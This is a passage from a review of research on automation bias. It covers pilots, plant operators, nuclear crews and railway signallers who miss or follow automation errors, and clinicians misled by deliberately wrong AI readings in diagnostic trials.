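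The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the people working alone. This may be partly because the second student had multiplications to do, while the instruments usually needed no action. Real co-pilots also have other work, so the multiplications made the test more realistic, but the test doesn't show how a second person with nothing else to do would perform. A parallel study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

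The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments. Another was told that they must check every directive. The third was also told that they must check every directive, and was taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

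| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors led people to follow about a third fewer wrong directives. Ordering people to check made no reliable difference by itself, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen had no effect. None of the interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern for the two types of error when they published the experiment in a journal.

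A plausible reason is that a wrong directive on the screen gives a trained person an occasion to check. When the aid gives no prompt, the person has to scan the instruments constantly in case something has gone wrong, which competes with their other tasks. It is easier to train someone in what to do at a particular moment than to train them to keep their attention on a gauge for an hour.

The 2010 review went further and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, because even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives. But a reduction of a third is worthwhile when it takes only a short explanation. The experiment tested the students straight after the training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

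### What happens to pilots' own skills

A pilot who notices that the automation has failed still has to fly the aircraft. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well experienced pilots could do this. The 16 volunteers all flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. In a full simulator, they flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different parts of the automation switched off. An assistant in the other seat carried out orders but offered no advice.

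The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was fairly good. During the arrival they flew by hand with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments and missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying, a difference that chance could explain. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. The worst result came in the missed approach, where they missed 38% of their assigned speeds while following the flight director by hand, but only 6% without it.

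Navigation was much worse. On these aircraft, a flight management computer normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Without it, pilots have to tune in radio beacons, read the chart, and keep track of where they are and what comes next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

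The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that announces such failures. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was odd, but they were less good at working out what. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots followed them until they set off the stall warning, and half the pilots set it off four times or more.

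This pattern matches a 1971 report by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight. The 747 pilots, however, had flown about 620 hours in the previous year, so it seems that a person can work every day and still not practice a skill that the machine has taken over. A flight management computer has a much higher degree of automation than a warning light, and pooled experiments from several fields suggest that people cope worse with a failure as the degree of automation rises.

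Pilots are supposed to maintain these skills by following what the computer does and checking it against the chart. To find out whether they did, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer running, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Mind wandering may also have taken up some of the students' attention in Skitka's experiment, where the aid did not improve their tracking.

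Casner and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it has replaced. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it because the researchers had not tested these pilots before their years with automation and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Pilots who daydream may navigate less carefully in any aircraft, and with 16 volunteers both correlations are imprecise. To find out, an airline would have to test its pilots' unaided navigation when they joined and again some years later.

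Casner and colleagues recommend more practice, and their data suggest that its content matters. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and those seven handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those but get little practice at diagnosing unfamiliar ones.

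## What did process-control experiments show about operators who must take over?

In refineries, dairies and power stations, computers keep temperatures, flows and pressures near their targets, and much of the time the operators only watch. When the automation fails or encounters a situation its designers did not foresee, the operators have to work out what is wrong and often control the plant by hand. The 747 pilots who lost track of their position without the flight management computer faced a similar demand. Process-control researchers have studied how well people take over, and whether taking over becomes harder as the machine does more of the work.

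### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why taking over might be hard. She observed that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

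Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent years watching a computer becomes more like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does. If the plant then behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they made a mistake. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than usual.

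Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People remember what they use often, and they learn a plant's behaviour mainly by trying things and seeing the results. In 1983, many people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

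Even an expert operator needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment and where it is heading, which researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching the automation is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer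 can. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also suggested that the plant shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it rarely needs human help and so gives operators the least practice.

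In the paper, Bainbridge argued from a mixture of experiments and observations, and she did not measure how much skill operators lose. The later study of 747 pilots fits her argument about knowledge better than her argument about manual skill.

### Trust, self-confidence and the switch to manual

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. Muir, Lee and Moray studied the choice between automatic and manual control in a microworld, a simplified computer simulation of a plant or vehicle used in laboratory experiments. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which has to heat milk enough to make it safe without overheating it. They could leave parts of the plant to automatic controllers or work them by hand. The experimenters introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the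 automation.

In Muir and Moray's experiments, participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to do the work themselves when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more.

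*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, describes trust as developing partly through analogy and emotion. This may explain the reaction to a harmless fault, which looks irrational if trust is just an estimate of how well the plant will perform. A small fault might make a controller seem like the kind of machine that breaks down, and that might even be a reasonable inference if the operator doesn't know what caused the fault.

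Lee and Moray found that trust alone did not explain whether people chose automatic or manual control, because people also consider how well they could do the job themselves. Participants generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and switched to manual when the opposite was true. If two operators distrust a controller equally, the one more confident in manual control may therefore take over, while the other leaves the controller running because taking over seems worse.

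Either feeling can be mistaken. Together with Bainbridge's argument, this suggests that an out-of-practice operator can go wrong in two ways. An operator who knows their skills have faded may stay with a failing controller too long, and one who doesn't know may take over from a sound controller and do worse. The fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI made the second kind of mistake.

How trust develops is less certain. Muir and Moray reported that it rested at first on faith that the machine would cope with situations the user had not seen, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than the original participants had. One possible explanation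 is that people who have grown up with computers start from a different level of trust, but the replication wasn't designed to test this.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin studied what operators check before they follow an aid's advice. Their microworld simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which has to keep the cabin air within safe limits. When a component fails, an aid diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against the system's readings before they act on it.

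Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, credit Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) with a way to measure complacency from this behaviour. The experimenters record how much of the relevant information an operator looks at. If verifying a diagnosis takes four readings and the operator opens only one, the check is incomplete even when the diagnosis is right. Experimenters can therefore measure complacency without waiting for an error or relying on later explanations like those the pilots gave in the false-fire experiment.

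Bahner and colleagues used this measure to test a form of training on 24 participants. They told some that the aid might fail, and let the others experience wrong diagnoses during practice. Those who had seen the aid fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not completely. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to show whether the training also reduced these commission errors.

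This result fits the finding by Skitka's team that explaining typical errors to students helped them. Failures are also safer in training than on the job. Bainbridge warned against making a working computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Röttger, Bali and Manzey (2009) used the same measure to compare levels of support. Operators looked up less information and intervened less often when the automation did more of the work. This would be harmless while the automation was right, but might leave them less prepared for a failure.

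### Does a higher degree of automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped to produce. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title). They were looking for what they call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

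The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from the lowest degree of automation to the highest and then by how well people had performed. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

To compare the two orders, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. For every possible pair of conditions, one asks whether the more automated condition also had the better result. If so, the pair agrees, and if it had the worse result, the pair disagrees. Without ties,

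tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Three conditions make three pairs. Tau is +1 if performance improves at each step, because all three pairs agree, and −1 if it worsens at each step. If two pairs agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about +0.33. A correction handles ties, so an experiment gets +0.82 if the most automated condition is better than the other two and those two tie.

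The researchers calculated a tau for each experiment and averaged them.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person must resume the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, performance was generally better while the automation worked and worse after it failed completely. The evidence that more automation reduced situation awareness was weaker. Four of the 11 experiments found no effect, and two found that awareness improved.

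The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses a situation with automation that also chooses the action. In a power station, for example, software might only report a leak in the cooling circuit, or also tell the operator which valve to close. For this comparison, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for resuming the task by hand. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of what is happening. They recommended that designers leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over matters. They also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

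The −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from Manzey's group. The researchers also chose this comparison while searching for factors that might explain the trade-off. The result justifies more experiments across this boundary, but it isn't established enough for designers to treat as a law.

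Ranks don't show how large an effect is. An experiment with only two conditions gets +1 or −1 for any significant difference, whether people take one second longer to respond or ten minutes. A small experiment that fails to detect a real difference gets 0, as if there were none. The −0.34 therefore shows the direction of the results and doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. None trained participants by exposing them to failures, as Bahner and colleagues had done, so the results might overstate the drawbacks for people with such training. The researchers found no differences between students and experts, but they had too few experts to rule them out.

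### A test with nuclear operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked more closely at the four experiments that did not use students as participants. Two used military personnel, who did a task outside their expertise in one and a futuristic task that only partly matched it in the other. That leaves the experiments with airline pilots, who did better in routine conditions with more automation, and air traffic controllers, for whom the degree of automation made no significant difference to any outcome. The table of results has no measure of how well the pilots took over.

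In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off on experts in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a nuclear power plant in detail. Eight licensed crews worked with a computerised system that guides operators through procedures. Each crew used four versions of it, from manual to highly automated.

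Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, the small valves that operate the main relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. Later, a disturbance such as a leak activated the relief system, and the reactor then shut down automatically. Each time, the crew needed to close a separate blocking valve quickly, or the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant.

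The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how quickly or how well they dealt with these events. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall.

The operators themselves, however, found it harder to work with the more automated versions and felt further out of the loop, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a slide presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning. The presentation also covers three other studies, two of which bear on this question. In an earlier experiment with automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient without harming performance during failures, but the participants were mostly engineers, and they worked alone. In an exploratory study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers looked for moments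 when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing and found 17 candidates. After plant experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the procedure system never failed. The fault was in a valve, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. They argued that a test of the lumberjack effect should make the aid disappear without warning, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical state of the relief system. The objection is strong because the 2014 analysis compared how people performed when they had to resume a task after the automation broke down. The simulator crews had to manage a plant fault that stopped the automated procedure, which is a related but different task.

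The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it can't show whether more automation helped these crews in routine operation, a benefit that might have come with worse performance during failures.

Wickens and colleagues' objection to the awareness measure is also convincing. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared their answers with those of experts. But knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind. They added that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. That is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it doesn't show that their questionnaire captured what the crews knew at the moment of failure.

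Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight because they matched the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators might have given low ratings because the automation was unfamiliar or because they disliked automation in general. Either explanation is possible. The ratings show that the operators had a problem with the more automated versions, but not that this problem affected how they controlled the plant.

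Eight crews are also very few. If every crew works under both of two conditions, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the conditions only if it is about 1.2 times as large as its spread across crews. A smaller loss could still be serious in a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's direct response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), kept their sceptical conclusion and added data from two more scenarios. They calculated that the larger set had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and it again showed no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely under those conditions, but the objection that the aid itself never failed still stands.

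### What counts as an automation failure?

The dispute then turned to how to define failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined it either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. One was Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, where a faulty sensor gave the automation a false altitude and the automatic throttle reduced power while the aircraft was still in the air. An engineer could say the throttle worked, since it responded as designed, but for the pilots the automation was doing something dangerous.

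Skraaning and Jamieson proposed separating such systemic failures, which arise from connections between parts, from the simple loss of an automated function. A further category covers hidden modes and other mismatches between the design and its users. These distinctions are a useful correction to the laboratory work. In a review of driving-automation research cited in the later exchange, only two studies had used systemic failures.

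In one of the fifteen commentaries that followed the paper, a critic accepted that the stuck valve resembled many real failures but still rejected the simulator result. Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so crews would have expected one after the first. The awareness questions also came only at the end, which gave crews time to work out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not found the task easy. Some never discovered that they should close the blocking valve, and others didn't apply the solution consistently in later scenarios. Even so, a crew that has just dealt with one stuck valve is less likely to be surprised by another.

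The same critic pointed to a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58% of them, people were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. These cases show that professionals can have these problems too. They can't show whether a higher degree of automation makes the problems more frequent, because the list leaves out the flights on which crews noticed a failure and recovered.

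Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that nobody can say how automated a real plant is. A nuclear plant contains many separate controllers, protective devices and automatic sequences, and people replace or supplement them in different combinations. When the two researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by counting these devices and timing their activity, they could justify almost any order. Several airlines similarly wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped the hierarchy because pilots can combine the autopilot and other functions in many ways.

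The objection is a stronger argument against predicting a whole plant's performance from one number than against comparing two versions of one aid. For example, a hospital can test software that names a disease against the same software with a treatment recommendation added, and the second version clearly does more.

### Expert signallers with automation they knew

Balfe and colleagues tested six railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience in a large London signal box, on the railway's training simulator. Signallers decide each train's route and the order in which trains pass through a junction. The participants worked in three ways already common on British railways: setting every route by hand, using preset routes for trains on the usual path, and using a system that read the timetable, resolved conflicts between trains and set the routes itself.

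Each session lasted half an hour. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it. They rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from one to nine, while the simulator scored the whole session against the timetable.

| Way of working | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Score for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
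| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75.2% |
| Preset routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 81.8% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 84.8% |

Signallers scored higher with either form of automation than when working by hand. The difference between the two forms was small enough to be due to chance, although scores varied least with automatic route setting. Workload stayed lowest with that system throughout, but it also rose most sharply when the platform closed. Signallers could often just watch before the closure, but afterwards they had to set routes around it and place electronic reminders on the track to stop the system from sending trains there. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect the effort of getting back into the task, which would fit Bainbridge's point that an operator needs time to build a picture of the process.

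The signallers coped despite the jump. Even after the closure, they reported less workload with automatic route setting than with manual work, partly because the system kept routing trains elsewhere.

The simulator produced no separate score for the disrupted half, so the experiment can't show directly whether automation helped or hurt during the closure. If the two halves counted equally, the automatic system could have done worse than manual work in the disrupted half only if it led by more than 19 percentage points in the normal half. A lead that large seems unlikely but is possible. The signallers also never had to continue after the automation stopped completely. Their results show that experts can benefit from a high degree of automation through a moderate disruption, but provide little evidence about a full takeover.

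### What would settle the question?

A decisive study would test experts with at least two versions of the same aid and compare the results with manual work. One version would only analyse the situation, and another would also recommend or carry out the action. The study would score the same task while the aid works and after it fails. Some crews should lose the aid without warning and others should receive a wrong instruction, because resuming a task and rejecting bad advice require different skills. The study should also include a faulty sensor that misleads a working aid, since real accidents happen that way.

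The experimenters would need to find out what operators know just before the failure. They could pause the simulator and ask for the current value of a reading and where it is heading. Some crews should go through the same failure without a pause, in case the questions make operators more alert. Measuring information sampling, as the life-support experiments did, would also record what operators had checked, without interrupting them.

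Such a study would need many crews, because each can provide only one unexpected failure. People are often worse at detecting the first failure of an automated system than later ones. If 90% of crews would notice the failure with the analysis-only version and 60% with the version that chooses the action, the experimenters would need about 32 crews for each version, or 64 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. The nuclear experiment had eight. Response times would provide more information per crew than a yes-or-no result, so measuring them might reduce the number needed. Even so, several training centres would probably have to run the same scenarios and pool their results.

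## What did medical trials show about clinicians given a computer's reading?

In trials of systems that classify an image, a sound or a trace, clinicians followed a good deal of wrong advice, even in trials where the computer made them more accurate overall. Divided attention does not seem to fully explain this overreliance. In the flight experiments, people missed the automation's failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, but a radiologist reading one mammogram has the evidence on screen and nothing else to watch.

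### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
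|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, although the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A trial without planted errors would therefore have made beginners look about as good as experienced readers. When the suggested category was too high, beginners also moved further towards it than the others did, which in practice can mean an unnecessary biopsy.

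The radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. If the beginners would have got 65% right unaided, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. Some of their wrong answers may also have differed from the AI's, because BI-RADS has several categories.

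The high share of planted errors, 30%, gave the researchers 324 encounters with wrong advice, but it also makes overall accuracy useless as a forecast. Across the 40 mammograms, the beginners were right about 62% of the time. If only 3% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the beginners had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the trial, they would have been right about 78% of the time.

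However, readers might respond differently to an AI that is rarely wrong. People who meet an error every three or four cases may become suspicious, so readers might follow a larger share of a more accurate AI's errors. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably had the opposite effect, by building trust. The experiment can't separate these influences. *Augmentation or erosion* classifies simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that they suggest a hypothesis but don't establish how large an effect is in practice. That seems right for the exact percentages, though a gap this wide is hard to dismiss.

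### How much does experience protect?

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the unaided readings that the mammogram experiment lacked. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

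Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. Even so, the experts did much better than the very experienced mammogram readers, who got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right. One possible reason is that a mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up the whole image, and readers can check it only by reading the mammogram again.

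### An AI that gets steadily worse

A clinician may also need to notice that a system has stopped working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its verdicts so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

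The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so the physicians must have rejected 58% of them and accepted 42%. Their accuracy was only eight percentage points above what tossing a coin would be expected to achieve. In each of the last three blocks, the physicians did worse with the AI than they did unaided. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI because they rejected some of its correct verdicts.

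Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Designers often recommend this to make people examine the evidence for themselves, but the groups did not differ over the whole session. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance. The result counts against the claim that judging first protects people, but it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

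The accuracy of this group's unaided first answers did not measurably change from block to block, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds. The participants could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's verdict. Their steady unaided accuracy also suggests that the mismatched pictures alone did not cause the collapse, although Schlicker and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the fall in reliability.

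Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. The physicians who judged first had become less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. They had some reason to, because the system was reported to be 96% accurate.

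A rough calculation shows why the decline was hard to notice. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of recordings unaided and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. The physician would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the second ten, five of the third and seven or eight of the last. Until the last ten, the physician could easily think the recordings were just difficult. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers should watch for such changes, since they can compare results across many patients.

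This trial tested a fast, extreme failure in a quiet room. A real system might deteriorate over months or recover from time to time, and a physician would usually know more about the patient than age group, sex and where the stethoscope was placed on the chest.

### Real errors and a ten-second limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI and the errors it made naturally. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI had been trained on one set of breast cancer images, and the test also included images from other sources. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

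The experts' average error fell with the AI from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 on the half of the images with no time limit, and from 15.3 points to 12.2 on the half with a ten-second countdown. Some of this gain may come from practice, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

The researchers then looked at a decision that depends on these estimates. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of that line. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the line to join the AI. In 29 of these the AI corrected a wrong judgement, and in 38 it overturned a right one. The AI therefore improved the average estimate without improving this decision, at least through the changes of side it prompted. (The difference between 38 and 29 could be chance.)

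Both the gain and the harm can come from compromise. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ (that distance + distance from final estimate to the AI's)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average reliance was 0.51. If the true value is 30%, the compromise is exactly right. If it is 22%, the expert has replaced a nearly correct estimate with one that wrongly puts the sample above the minimum for genetic testing. The laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour DNA, which could cause it to miss a mutation.

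The study's headline automation bias rate of 7% comes from the 38 overturned judgements. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. But the 7% is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the expert started out right and the AI was wrong in, say, 150 cases, the rate among those would be 25%. On the other hand, people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 might have gone from right to wrong without the AI, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how many.

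Time pressure did not change the rate of overturned judgements, which was 19 in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out chance. There is better evidence that pressure increases reliance on the AI, as average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. A countdown is an imperfect stand-in for the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from a backlog of cases.

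### A clear gain with fetal heart traces

During labour, a monitor records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Clinicians study the trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen, and often disagree about what it shows. In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026) asked 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainees in 23 countries to predict from such traces whether the baby's blood would be too acidic at birth. Each could judge up to 100 cases on a website. For a random two-thirds of the cases, different for each clinician, software called DeepCTG showed its estimate of the risk and the features of the trace that the estimate was based on.

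Clinicians were right 54.0% of the time without the software and 61.4% with it. They recognised 61.7% of the babies with acidic blood, up from 49.3%, and the number of false alarms did not change significantly. Midwives, obstetricians and trainees all improved.

The published figures show how often clinicians disagreed with the software and which of them was right, so readers can separate the gain from the harm.

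| Share of clinicians' predictions that were right | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| When the software was right | 59% | 71% |
| When the software was wrong | 42% | 38% |
| All cases | 54.0% | 61.4% |

(The article seems to have swapped the two disagreement rates, which should be 41.0% without assistance and 31.6% with it. Only that order gives its overall rate of 34.6%.)

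DeepCTG helped clinicians considerably when it was right and did little harm when it was wrong, and even that harm may be due to chance. The larger problem was that clinicians relied on it too little. It was right about 71% of the time, so clinicians who copied it would have done better than those who used it as advice. They relied on it too little even though the website told them after every case whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues hoped this sort of feedback would help people using software do better than either could alone.

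Ben M'Barek and colleagues also report that success rates varied less between clinicians with the software, with the standard deviation falling from 12.0 to 8.2 percentage points. A difference in the number of cases could account for most of this drop. Each clinician judged about twice as many cases with the software as without, and an average over more cases varies less by chance. If chance explained all of the original variation, doubling the cases would by itself have cut the standard deviation from 12.0 to about 8.5.

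As in the mammogram experiment, the mix of cases was artificial. Half the babies had acidic blood, compared with 19% in the database that supplied the traces. If clinicians recognised each kind of case as well as they did in the trial, then in 1,000 births with the database's mix they would identify about 117 of the 190 affected babies with the software and 94 without it. They would raise more than 300 false alarms either way.

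In *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned women in labour at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland to monitoring with or without software that interprets the fetal heart rate. The trial included over 47,000 women and found no difference in poor outcomes for the babies (relative risk 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), as Ben M'Barek and colleagues report. Critics blamed the trial's design, the software's performance and a lack of staff training. Even a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it in time and the action works.

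### Which cockpit findings reappear in the clinic?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared human-factors research with healthcare research. They reviewed 40 studies published up to 2015, only six of them from healthcare, in which people made errors with an aid whose output they could have checked. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although the prevailing view in human-factors research was that it occurs only when people do several at once. Usually, the single task involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's answer was hard to verify.

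This explains the mammogram results better than divided attention does. A pilot can check a warning about a gauge with a glance, but a radiologist who checks a BI-RADS category has to read the whole mammogram again. The ease of checking may also help explain why computers have done well in colonoscopy, where software marks a suspected growth and the doctor can look at that spot immediately. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The explanation is tentative, because few of the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

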